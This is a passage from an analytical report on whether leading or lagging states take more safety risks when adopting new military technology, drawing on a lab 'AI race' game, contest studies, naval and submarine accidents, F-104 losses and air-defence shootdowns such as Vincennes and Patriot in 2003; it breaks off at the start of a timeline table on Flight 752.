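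Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, leaders were more likely than laggards to choose it again. For these players, the analysis adds 0.466 to the effect of a lead (p = 0.011), which reverses its sign. The further adjustments for the rival's last move are small enough to be due to chance, so the differences between the first and second rows, and between the third and fourth, don't mean much.

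In this game, the player in front had always chosen Unsafe more often than the other player, because an Unsafe move gained half a step more than a Safe one. Leaders differed in whether they had since gone back to playing Safe, and they tended to stick with whichever move they were now playing. Some of those still playing Unsafe probably just liked doing so, which would explain both their lead and their next move.

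For the same reason, winners had higher average rates of Unsafe play than losers. The rules guaranteed this in every race that didn't end in a tie.

In the simpler analysis, which doesn't separate players by their last moves, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore too strong a summary of what these players did.

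The rules also gave laggards an unusually good reason to play Unsafe. A player sure to lose would earn more each round by doing so and could not suffer a setback. With a 90% maximum, the loser could even score more than the winner. If one player always chose Unsafe, and the other played Safe once and Unsafe for the remaining eight rounds, the loser would collect 16.6 points while the winner would expect only 11.8. In a real race, a state that fields an unreliable weapon can still suffer accidents if it falls behind. The game should therefore have made laggards look more reckless than they would be in a real race, but it produced only weak evidence that they were reckless.

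### Sixth place and seventeenth place

Weightlifting offers a much larger test, with professionals competing for prizes they care about. Each lifter announces a weight before each of six attempts. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announcement shows how much risk the lifter means to take. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) analysed the attempts of 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European championships from 1990 to 2006. A lifter's place often changes several times, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person's choices when ahead and when behind.

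Weightlifters generally took more risk when they were behind. In the preferred estimates, an athlete in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than the same athlete would in first place, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. The difference was about 0.9 kilograms in simpler estimates. The extra risk shrank below sixth place, and athletes ranked below seventeenth chose much the same weights as leaders did.

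The weight lifters announced rose most between first and second place and between third and fourth. A leader has nothing to gain from a change of rank, and the lifter in fourth is just short of a medal. The distance to rivals also mattered. Compared with lifters who had close rivals both above and below them, those close behind one rival and well ahead of the next announced 1.2 kilograms more, and those far behind one rival and just ahead of the next announced 1.2 kilograms less.

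This pattern closely resembles the formal result that competitors who are slightly behind gamble, while those too far behind to catch up don't. The effect on failures was small, however. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the bolder choices of athletes in sixth place lowered their chance of success by only about two percentage points.

When attempting the same weight, a lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than one in first. Genakos and Pagliero think this was probably due to pressure, since lifters also did worse at the Olympics and world championships than at the less prestigious European championships. Tiredness explained little of the difference. On these figures, leaders chose safer lifts but failed more often. A leading military could likewise have cautious AI policies but make more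 mistakes per use if the people carrying out those policies were under more pressure.

Evidence from skiing fits the idea that competitors take more risk the further behind they are. *The Influence of Ability, Rank, and Gender on Risk-Taking in Contests* (Feess, Jost and Müller, 2016) found that World Cup skiers were more likely to drop out of the second race the lower they had placed in the first. But the study measured risk by dropouts, and skiers can also drop out because they make a mistake on a safe line.

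### Underdogs with one rival

Competitors with very little chance of winning don't always play safe. In *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck had 720 students compete in pairs for a prize of about €10. Each player could pay to add a point to their score, and one player, the favourite, paid less to do so. One player's score also included a random number. In some groups the favourite chose whether this number ranged from −2 to 2 or from −4 to 4, and in others the underdog chose.

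| Underdog's extra cost, out of a prize of 100 | Underdogs choosing the wider range | Favourites choosing the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 16 | 59% | 33% |
| 52 | 73% | 32% |

Favourites and underdogs took similar risks when they were almost equal. As the gap grew, underdogs took more risks, and those furthest behind took the most.

The lifters in seventeenth place behaved differently, probably because they had little chance of winning whatever they did. The underdogs had only one rival to beat, and a wider range helped them even if they were badly outmatched. If every number in the range is equally likely, a player who is a point behind wins 25% of the time with the narrow range and 37.5% with the wide one. Whether a state gambles therefore depends not only on how weak it is but also on whether the gamble could plausibly close the gap.

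Leaders sometimes have good reason to take risks too. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two players who each chose a safe or a risky strategy at the same time. Their model predicted that risk-taking would depend on the size of any lead and on whether the players' risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. Participants in their experiment mostly behaved as predicted.

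Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader is one point ahead of a laggard, and that either can take a gamble with equal chances of adding three points to its score or subtracting three. If only the laggard gambles, each side wins half the time. If both gamble, the leader wins 75% of the time when the outcomes are independent, and every time when the gambles succeed or fail together. Two militaries that adopt similar AI for the same job may find that it works for both or for neither. The leader could then protect its position by copying the laggard's gamble, even if it would prefer that neither side gamble.

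Studies of fund managers conflict on whether leaders or laggards take more risk, so any general rule about leaders is unreliable. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) review one study in which managers with below-average results at mid-year made their portfolios riskier, and another in which the leading managers took more risk.

### Checking before acting

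None of these competitors had to choose how much to test something before using it. Brookins and colleagues studied a choice closer to this one in their own experiment. Participants saw 15 face-down cards and had to predict whether most were red or green. They could turn over cards first, but this left them less time or money for other predictions. Someone who guessed early could make more predictions but would get more of them wrong, much as a military that tests less can field more systems.

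When participants knew nothing about how others were doing, those competing for rewards sometimes checked more cards than those paid for their own results alone. This reversed when participants could see both how much their peers had checked and how well they had scored, which showed them whether checking less helped. Competitors then checked less. Seeing only one of these had little effect on them.

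### From players to states

These experiments can show that ordinary people respond to a rival's moves or to a gap in the score, but not how large the same effects would be in a defence ministry. In the AI race experiment, the screen showed each player's setback risk and the rival's last move. Armed forces often know neither, so officials may copy a shortcut they only imagine the other side has taken.

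One person also made each choice in the AI race, with no bureaucracy involved. In a military, a programme manager facing a deadline might behave like a lifter in fourth place. A test engineer might have the authority to delay the system, or might be ignored.

Setbacks in the AI race game harmed only the player who had taken the risk. When a targeting system fails, most of the harm may fall on civilians or a neighbouring country, so a state may be less careful than a player protecting their own winnings. The players also had only a few pounds at stake. The weightlifters had careers to lose, so their behaviour is some evidence that competitors who are close behind take extra risks even when the stakes are high, though those stakes were still far lower than the risk of starting a war.

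The players in the AI race experiment were also matched with strangers and started level. None had spent decades as the leading power or had allies who depended on that lead. The experiment covers leaders and laggards in a single contest, but it does not test whether an incumbent that falls behind in one technology would gamble more than a challenger in the same position.

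## Whether capacity prevents accidents: warships, submarines and jets

Incumbents and challengers have been adopting dangerous new weapons for more than a century. Their accidents are better evidence than any laboratory game of whether rich, experienced militaries are safe. The capacity (money and flexibility) that lets a state adopt a weapon early might also help it prevent accidents, or it might just let the state take risks sooner and on a larger scale.

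Researchers disagree about how well a good organization can prevent accidents. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which Sagan applied to nuclear weapons, is that complex and tightly coupled systems will eventually have a serious failure. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarizes this as happening "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". High-reliability theory grew out of research that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Its supporters are more optimistic. In Sagan's description, they believe that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

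Both theories are hard to refute. A believer in normal accidents can say that an organization with a clean record just hasn't had its disaster yet, and a believer in high reliability can say that an organization that had a disaster wasn't managed well enough. Bourrier (2011) adds that both theories apply to far fewer cases than people tend to assume. It is more useful to look at what particular armed forces did before and after their accidents.

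Reliability can also conflict with safety. A gun crew that always fires on time is reliable, but it may achieve this by leaving the fire doors open.

### Three explosions at Jutland

In the early twentieth century, Britain was the leading naval power and Germany its main challenger. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 and soon afterwards the first battlecruisers, which had a battleship's heavy guns but were faster and had thinner armour. Germany then built its own ships of both types.

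The British and German fleets met off Jutland, in the North Sea, on May 31, 1916. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, counts 151 British warships and 99 German ones. Britain kept control of the North Sea, but it lost six major ships and suffered 6,768 casualties, while Germany lost two major ships and suffered 3,058 casualties.

Three of the six British ships were the battlecruisers *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*. Each took only a few hits and blew up within seconds. According to Jutland 1916's *Battleship Design and Anti Flash*, 3,309 men died on them, more than half of all the British dead.

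A heavy naval gun fired each shell with a separate charge of propellant. Crews stored the propellant, called cordite in the Royal Navy, in magazines deep inside the ship and hoisted it to the gun turret when needed. Fire doors along the route were meant to stop a flash in the turret from reaching the magazine.

Nicholas Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, argues that British crews had defeated this protection in order to fire faster. According to Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland*, British officers believed that firing as quickly as possible at the start of a battle would disrupt the enemy's aim. Captains therefore took on more ammunition than their magazines could hold. Crews first kept the extra charges in flame-resistant boxes, but these were slow to use, so crews gradually began stacking charges in the open, in the turrets and the passages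 below them. Naval Gazing (2018) adds that they opened many of the protective cases before battle and removed most of the fire doors.

Senior officers knew about the risk and largely accepted it. However, according to Jutland 1916's *Gunnery Performance*, the fleet's commander, Admiral Jellicoe, told the battlecruiser commander, Vice-Admiral Beatty, in late 1915 that the push for speed was "being carried to excess".

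The British navy got little in return for the risk of firing fast. Wavell Room estimates that in the opening phase of the battle, the German battlecruisers hit the British ones 44 times and were hit 17 times. Fast firing wasn't the only reason for the poor result, since the light and wind favoured the Germans, but it clearly didn't overwhelm them.

### Armour, propellant or people

Beatty blamed the ships' armour, and most historians agree that it was too thin. Armour made up 14% of *Queen Mary*'s weight (3,900 of 27,000 tons), compared with 21% for the German battlecruiser *Seydlitz* (5,200 of 24,600 tons).

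British propellant was also more dangerous than German propellant. British cordite caught fire easily, became less stable with age and came in silk bags. German propellant was slower to ignite, and the Germans kept their main charges in brass cases. In July 1917, the British battleship *Vanguard* blew up at anchor, most probably because its cordite exploded by accident. Cordite could evidently destroy a ship without the shortcuts that Lambert describes.

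The best evidence for Lambert's explanation is the survival of *Lion*, Beatty's flagship. It had much the same design as *Queen Mary* and used the same propellant, but its chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had insisted on limiting the number of charges in the open, despite considerable opposition. A German shell hit one of *Lion*'s turrets and started a fire that killed nearly a hundred men, but the ship didn't blow up. Grant's precautions may not fully explain this, because the top of the turret blew off and let the explosion escape upwards. Still, the two ships are the closest we have to a comparison in which only the crew's habits differed.

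The explanations given by Beatty and his critics are more compatible than their argument suggests. Thin armour let a shell in, cordite burned violently, and loose charges let the fire spread to the magazine. Designers had chosen thinner armour years earlier to gain speed, and crews added to the risk by leaving charges loose each time they prepared for battle.

Britain, the incumbent, had a bigger fleet than Germany, more experience and plenty of money. It brought 28 modern battleships and nine battlecruisers to Jutland against Germany's 16 and five. Britain therefore had less need than Germany to take risks for speed, but it took them because its officers thought speed won battles.

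### The fire aboard *Seydlitz*

The Germans had already had a warning at the Battle of Dogger Bank on January 24, 1915, when a British shell pierced the armour around one of the rear turrets of *Seydlitz*. According to Admiral Reinhard Scheer's memoir, *Germany's High Sea Fleet in the World War*, the shell set fire to a charge waiting to be loaded, and flames shot up into the turret and down to the ammunition room. The men there tried to escape through a door to the neighbouring turret's ammunition room, but the fire followed them and burned out the second turret as well. Both gun crews died almost instantly, but the ship survived after its crew flooded the ammunition rooms. Accounts of the number of dead range from 120 to 190.

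A German inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Conclusions after the Dogger Bank Battle*, the captain, Moritz von Egidy, told his gunnery officer that if they could lose 190 men and almost the whole ship by obeying regulations, the regulations "are somehow wrong". The fault therefore lay in the rules themselves, unlike in the British case, where crews had broken sensible ones.

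The inquiry recommended specific changes:

- Hoists should have doors that closed by themselves after each charge passed.
- Crews should uncover charges only just before loading them, and shouldn't let them pile up in the turrets.
- Padlocks should secure the doors between neighbouring turrets' ammunition rooms, and the turret officer should keep the key.

The navy made most of the recommended changes before its next major battle. At Jutland, a shell hit *Seydlitz* in the working chamber of a rear turret, the same kind of place as at Dogger Bank. The hit knocked out the turret but did not have the disastrous results of the earlier one, according to History of War's *SMS Seydlitz*. The crew had also learned from Dogger Bank. In an account from aboard the ship in Weapons and Warfare's *Seydlitz, heavily damaged during the battle of Jutland*, an officer hears the same report of smoke as he did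 there and orders the magazine flooded "almost mechanically".

These reforms were only part of what saved the German battlecruisers, though historians often give them the credit. *Seydlitz* had survived the first fire before the reforms. The inquiry found that only the main charges outside their protective tins had burned, even though the heat had melted the zinc of some tins. The reforms probably helped stop fire from spreading from one turret to another, but safer propellant and packaging may have done more to keep the ship from blowing up.

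Germany's rank as a challenger doesn't explain why it learned. The German inquiry had excellent evidence because *Seydlitz* returned with most of its crew alive and its burned turrets open to inspection. When a British battlecruiser exploded, nearly everyone aboard died, leaving few witnesses.

### How Britain handled the blame

The British navy did investigate. Rear Admiral Frederick Tudor, who was responsible for its equipment, interviewed the few survivors. He and two colleagues concluded that gun crews had ignored the cordite rules to fire faster. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, wrote to Beatty that his ships had "to a certain extent subordinated" safety to speed.

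Beatty was furious. In December 1916, Jellicoe became the navy's professional head and Beatty replaced him as fleet commander. Jellicoe then suppressed Tudor's findings and forced the Admiralty to retract its letter, according to Wavell Room. When Lambert wrote about the Admiralty's original verdict 82 years after the battle, he could find no earlier published report of it.

The navy nevertheless corrected some of its practice by changing its battlecruisers' orders, but it hid the reason. Later officers and designers inherited a misleading explanation that blamed the armour rather than the people, and so they lacked knowledge that would have helped them prevent another accident.

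### A Soviet submarine in a hurry

Nuclear submarines provide a better test of capacity because both sides operated them for decades. The United States put the first one, USS *Nautilus*, into service in 1954. The Soviet Union started later but soon built more than any other country.

K-19 was the Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The historian Taylor Downing thinks the Soviets built it too hastily because they were trying to catch up with the United States, according to InsideHook's *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster*. Several people died during its construction.

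Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, reconstructs what went wrong on K-19 from Russian and Western sources, which sometimes conflict. During tests of one of the submarine's two reactors, the pressure reached about 400 atmospheres, twice the design limit, because the gauges weren't working. The captain, who was in charge of the test, didn't report it, so nobody repaired the strained pipes.

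On July 4, 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, one of those pipes leaked and the reactor lost its cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, but fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, initially about 6–7% as much as at full power. Without cooling, the fuel can melt. The crew built a new cooling system from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment, including the weapons. Teams of three worked beside the reactor for five to ten minutes at a time, in gas masks and raincoats.

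The improvised system worked, but seven of the men died of radiation sickness within about ten days. Estimates of the eventual death toll go as high as 30, out of a crew of 139.

Some of Ølgaard's sources say K-19 had no emergency cooling system because installing one would have delayed the submarine. If so, this is a very clear case of a laggard skipping a safety measure to catch up. Another source, however, says the system was installed but failed. The crew could also have prevented the accident by reporting the overpressure, so haste wasn't the only cause.

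### How the United States lost *Thresher*

The technological leader had its own disaster less than two years later. USS *Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, quiet submarines that could dive far deeper than earlier ones. On April 10, 1963, it sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard.

The navy never established the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

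The navy had good reason to distrust the joints. During *Thresher*'s last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic method to check joints that it wasn't otherwise working on, but only as many as it could without delaying the vessel. It checked 145 and found that 14% were substandard. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints, so at that rate more than 400 were probably substandard.

According to a later analysis of declassified records, published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2023), there was probably no major flood. The crew of the ship escorting *Thresher* heard compressed air and then the collapsing hull, but not the roar that a major flood should have made. The analysis suggests that smaller leaks made the submarine too heavy and that the loss of power then doomed it.

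In its view, the underlying mistake was to raise the maximum depth from 700 feet to 1,300 without appreciating the danger. Designers had strengthened equipment from shallower submarines when they should have designed new equipment, and the emergency procedures were also old. The navy didn't finish computer studies of how to recover from an emergency at 1,300 feet until after *Thresher* had sunk. Those studies showed that the system for blowing the ballast tanks was too weak.

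This resembles Perrow's picture of a normal accident. A leak, an electrical fault, a reactor shutdown and a block of ice combined, and the crew had only minutes to respond. But engineers could have found most of the faults separately. The ballast system failed when the navy tested it on *Thresher*'s sister ship *Tinosa*, which was still under construction. Ice had formed on strainers that weren't supposed to be there. An earlier test of the same kind might have saved *Thresher*.

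The navy already had a remedy but hadn't applied it to *Thresher*. After a shutdown, a reactor still holds enough heat to drive the engines for a few minutes. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, had approved a procedure for using that heat to surface, but only for the first American submarine to carry ballistic missiles. *Thresher*'s crew had orders to cut off the steam instead. The navy later extended the procedure to all its nuclear submarines.

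A leader in a technology can therefore take a great deal of risk without meaning to. In this case, the leader had no older deep-diving submarine to copy, and its success with shallower ones gave it false confidence in equipment and procedures that were not suited to greater depths.

### What SUBSAFE changed

The navy set up a safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. It aims only to keep submarines watertight and to ensure that they can surface if they flood. Other programmes cover fires, weapons and reactors.

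Within those limits, the rules are strict. The navy certifies each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing, and requires a signed record for every piece of critical work. If a record is missing, the navy doesn't certify the submarine, however good the work was. A shipyard that opens a critical system must document the repair and restore the system to its certified condition.

SUBSAFE also separates people whose interests conflict. Programme managers handle costs and schedules, engineers with independent authority decide whether to allow exceptions to the technical rules, and a separate safety office does the audits. A manager under pressure to deliver a submarine needs the engineers' approval to waive a test that is holding it up.

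Sullivan told Congress that the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, compared with about 13 at the old rate. That submarine was USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said it probably sank from causes the programme wouldn't have prevented. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine sank in the programme's first 50 years.

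Both men helped to run the programme they describe, but a missing submarine is hard to hide. The more serious problem is that much else changed after 1963. The earlier figure includes primitive submarines from the First World War era, while the later one covers mostly nuclear submarines with better-trained crews. The totals also depend on which sinkings one counts. Cox (2018), in *H-019-3*, a history from the navy's historical command, notes that some submarines sank before they entered service or after they left it, and others returned to service after salvage.

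*A 60-year statistical assessment* finds that, for every 500 submarines available, 0.92 sank each year between 1946 and 1974 and 0.31 between 1975 and 2005, a fall of two thirds. But the first period includes SUBSAFE's first 11 years, so the comparison can't isolate the programme's effect.

SUBSAFE is strong evidence for the high-reliability view that an organization can greatly reduce a particular kind of failure. It also shows how safety can decline. By the mid-1980s, the navy had gone two decades without losing a certified submarine, and its own reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had started to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The navy tightened the programme before another submarine sank, but only because it was still looking for problems when nothing seemed wrong.

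### The two submarine fleets compared

Ølgaard tried to compare accident rates per reactor-year, meaning one reactor in service for one year. The comparison runs to 1994 and leaves out collisions, groundings and reports with too little credible information. A severe accident is one that sank the ship, forced the navy to scrap it or replace its reactors, or killed more than five people.

| | Soviet/Russian ships | American, British and French ships |
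|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 7,700 | 4,100 |
| All accidents | 35 (4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years) | 6 (1.5 per 1,000) |
| Severe accidents | 20 (2.6 per 1,000) | 3 (0.7 per 1,000) |
| Reactor accidents | 16 (2.1 per 1,000) | 0 |

The Soviet side had 6.7 times as many severe accidents as the West. In the earlier formula, its *N* was 1.9 times as large and its *p* about 3.5 times as large, so most of the difference came from a higher risk per use.

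Counting severe accidents per reactor also makes the Soviet fleet look safer than counting them per vessel, because most Soviet submarines had two reactors while Western ones had one. If every Soviet vessel had had two, the Soviet fleet's severe accident rate per vessel would have been about seven times the Western rate.

The Western countries' clean record on reactor accidents probably isn't luck, since at the Soviet rate they would have had eight or nine. But outsiders know much more about Soviet accidents than about American ones, and Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. That could explain why some leaks and fires are missing from the record, but a series of reactor meltdowns would be harder to conceal for decades.

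The gap almost disappears if we count only submarines that sank in operation and stayed on the seabed. By 1994, the United States had lost two in 3,600 reactor-years and the Soviet Union three in 7,700, so the American rate per reactor-year was higher. Allowing for two reactors in each Soviet submarine, the Soviet rate per submarine-year was somewhat higher, but there were too few losses to say much about which fleet was worse.

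The American losses differ more clearly from the Soviet and Russian ones in timing. Both American submarines sank in the 1960s, and the United States hasn't lost a nuclear submarine at sea since. The Soviet Union lost K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and K-278 in 1989, and Russia lost *Kursk* in 2000. Arctic Portal also lists K-429, which sank in 1983 and later returned to service, and K-159, which sank in 2003.

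### Why the Soviet fleet kept having accidents

Inexperience explains some of the early Soviet record. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Subs* reports that sailors nicknamed one of the first four nuclear submarines "Automat" because it automatically came back from sea with something broken, on average after a day. Novel designs added to the risk. Of the nine accidents in which a Soviet reactor lost its cooling, four involved reactors cooled by liquid metal instead of water, and the rest occurred in early ships.

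But some mistakes recurred long after the technology was new. In February 1965, workers refuelling the submarine K-11 were lifting the lid of a reactor with a crane. The control rods, which prevent a chain reaction, were attached to the lid. Nobody had correctly marked how high the crane could safely go, and the instruments that should have warned of a chain reaction were off. The workers raised the lid too far, and the reactor started up in the open. Seven people suffered radiation injuries.

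According to one Western account, the same thing had happened in the same reactor five days earlier. Experts had investigated, settled on the wrong cause and told the workers to carry on. Twenty years later, in August 1985, another Soviet submarine had an uncontrolled chain reaction during refuelling.

Secrecy must have made such repetition more likely, because crews couldn't learn from accidents they had never heard about. According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, the Soviet navy kept the details of K-8's loss, which killed 52 people, secret until 1991. Even in 2003, the head of the Russian navy admitted to only one reactor accident, K-19's, when Bellona (2003) pressed him.

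In the 1980s, the Soviet Union also responded to new American missiles in Europe by sending its missile submarines on more patrols close to the American coast. According to an account from the Naval Submarine League, submarines went out two or three times a year even though the repair yards couldn't keep up, and one crew's training "had never been so chaotic". The challenger was using its submarines more and looking after them less, so both *N* and *p* rose.

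The Soviet Union was still taking similar risks after a quarter of a century of experience. This is better evidence for the case against challengers than K-19 is, because many new technologies start badly, including American ones. But Soviet problems came from secrecy and poor maintenance as well as from rivalry, and the submarine record can't show how much each mattered.

### Jet fighters without enough mechanics

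West Germany's experience with jets shows that accidents can happen when a state has the money for a technology but not yet the skilled people to use it. West Germany was an American ally, so its accidents did not result from trying to overtake the leading power.

West Germany had no air force from 1945 until 1956. Within a few years, it was receiving hundreds of F-104 Starfighters, an American jet that was among the fastest in the world and unforgiving to fly. Lockheed had designed it as a high-altitude interceptor, but West Germany also wanted it for reconnaissance and low-level attacks, including nuclear ones, in the cloud and rain of northern Europe. Many pilots had trained in the clear skies of Arizona, and the new air force was short of skilled mechanics.

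West Germany eventually lost nearly a third of its Starfighters in accidents, and more than a hundred pilots died. The losses caused a political crisis in the mid-1960s. Johannes Steinhoff, who became air force chief in 1966, improved training, maintenance and ejection seats, and the accident rate then fell.

The F-104 itself was part of the problem, since the US Air Force also had a very poor safety record with it despite having more experience. But the reforms reduced German losses without replacing the aircraft, so weak training and maintenance must have caused some of the crashes.

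The United States had suffered its own losses when it changed to jets in the late 1940s and 1950s. Its navy also had to land faster, heavier aircraft on carriers built for propeller planes. Angled flight decks, better landing aids and standard procedures helped make this safer. American losses had the causes one would expect in a country that adopted jets first and in large numbers. West Germany could buy more mature technology and benefit from American training, but it expanded too quickly to take full advantage of adopting jets later.

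The order in which a state acquires money and trained people therefore matters for adoption-capacity theory. West Germany, like the Russian army with its radios at Tannenberg, had the equipment before it had enough people who could use it properly.

### Who learned, and how fast

Neither incumbents nor challengers consistently learned faster from accidents in these cases. Imperial Germany, a challenger, rewrote its ammunition rules within 16 months of the fire aboard *Seydlitz*. The United States, the technological leader, created the SUBSAFE safety program within two months of losing *Thresher*. Britain, an incumbent, and the Soviet Union, a challenger, both hid the causes of accidents to protect reputations.

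Type of government doesn't explain the difference neatly either. Britain had an elected parliament and a free press, but its admirals still suppressed an awkward finding for decades, while Egidy, who served an emperor, could say openly that the regulations were wrong. It seems to have mattered more whether the people who found a fault had enough authority to make others act on it. Tudor lost that authority when his superiors changed, whereas SUBSAFE's engineers and auditors hold theirs permanently and don't answer to the manager responsible for finishing the submarine on time.

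That is encouraging for any incumbent or challenger that wants to adopt military AI safely, because it can create an independent testing office without first changing its rank or its constitution. But the office has to keep doing its job under the pressure of a race. The navy started SUBSAFE after a catastrophe had made delay acceptable, and it could keep inspecting submarines because nobody expected to need them all immediately. The crews of the British battlecruisers, by contrast, were preparing for a battle that might begin at any time.

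The armed forces in these cases also had an unusually strong reason to learn from accidents, since the people who died were mostly their own. A military may never find out that its AI targeting system picked out the wrong car. German investigators could also see which charges had burned and which hadn't, whereas an AI system may leave no such trace unless its designers have made it keep detailed records.

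All three technologies are famous partly because they went wrong. A navy that tested carefully and had no disaster would be unlikely to attract the same attention, so these cases can't show how often capacity prevents accidents. It is also hard to separate the effect of a country's rank from its other traits. The Soviet Union was a challenger, a laggard at the start, a secretive dictatorship and the owner of the largest nuclear submarine fleet, and it is hard to tell from its record which of these did the most harm.

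## Whether experience prevents errors with automated air defences

Automated air defence is a closer precedent for military AI than battlecruisers or submarines, because when a system picks the wrong target, the victims are usually outsiders rather than its own crew. It is also closer because of its speed. For decades, air-defence crews have had only seconds to decide whether to trust a computer.

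Most automated air defences follow fixed rules and don't learn from data as modern AI does, but both require commanders to decide how much to leave to the machine. In some modes an air defence system fires unless a person stops it, and in others it only proposes targets. American crews had more experience than almost anyone, which ought to have helped them judge when to trust the system, but they still shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003.

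### A climbing airliner

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. The navy had first sent Aegis to sea only five years earlier.

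According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew of USS *Vincennes* misread the system's data on an airliner's altitude, speed and bearing. They concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, when it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. Some of the crew also reported an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* adds that another American ship, USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before *Vincennes* fired.

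The first official account included the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor.

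Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Fogarty blamed the operators, not Aegis. But the system's design may have contributed to the error. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the numbers for Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped. An operator who called up the wrong number would have seen the correct altitude of a different aircraft.

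Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as one of too little trust in a machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. That goes further than the press accounts of the inquiry, in which the crew misread correct data. The difference matters for prevention, because a clearer screen would address misreading, but a crew that disbelieves the system needs better reasons to trust it.

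A captain gave the order to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, so automatic firing didn't cause the disaster. His superiors contributed mainly by sending the ship to fight underneath a civilian air route. Afterwards, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Carlucci even had an administrative censure withdrawn.

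### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and none did any damage. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

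One of the causes the board identified was a machine failure. Allied aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, but it "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars to notice a mistake.

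Another cause was that the army had chosen to run the system largely automatically and had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But Iraq fired few missiles, and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against its own side, even though it shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 allied sorties. The share was high because there were so few real targets. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%. A crew that trusts every alarm will therefore do much more harm, relative to the good it does, in a war with few enemy missiles than in one with many.

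The operators were less likely to catch these errors than their years of service might suggest. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an army briefing, control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Progress was uneven, and the Army struggled to teach operators what it had learned. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that a unit preparing to test a Patriot upgrade in 2005 and 2006 was completing its training events without meeting its performance objectives.

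### A battery with the wrong north

On January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American forces were using, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack and placed mobile air-defence units around Tehran. One of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard.

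The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the sequence, partly from Iranian reports:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
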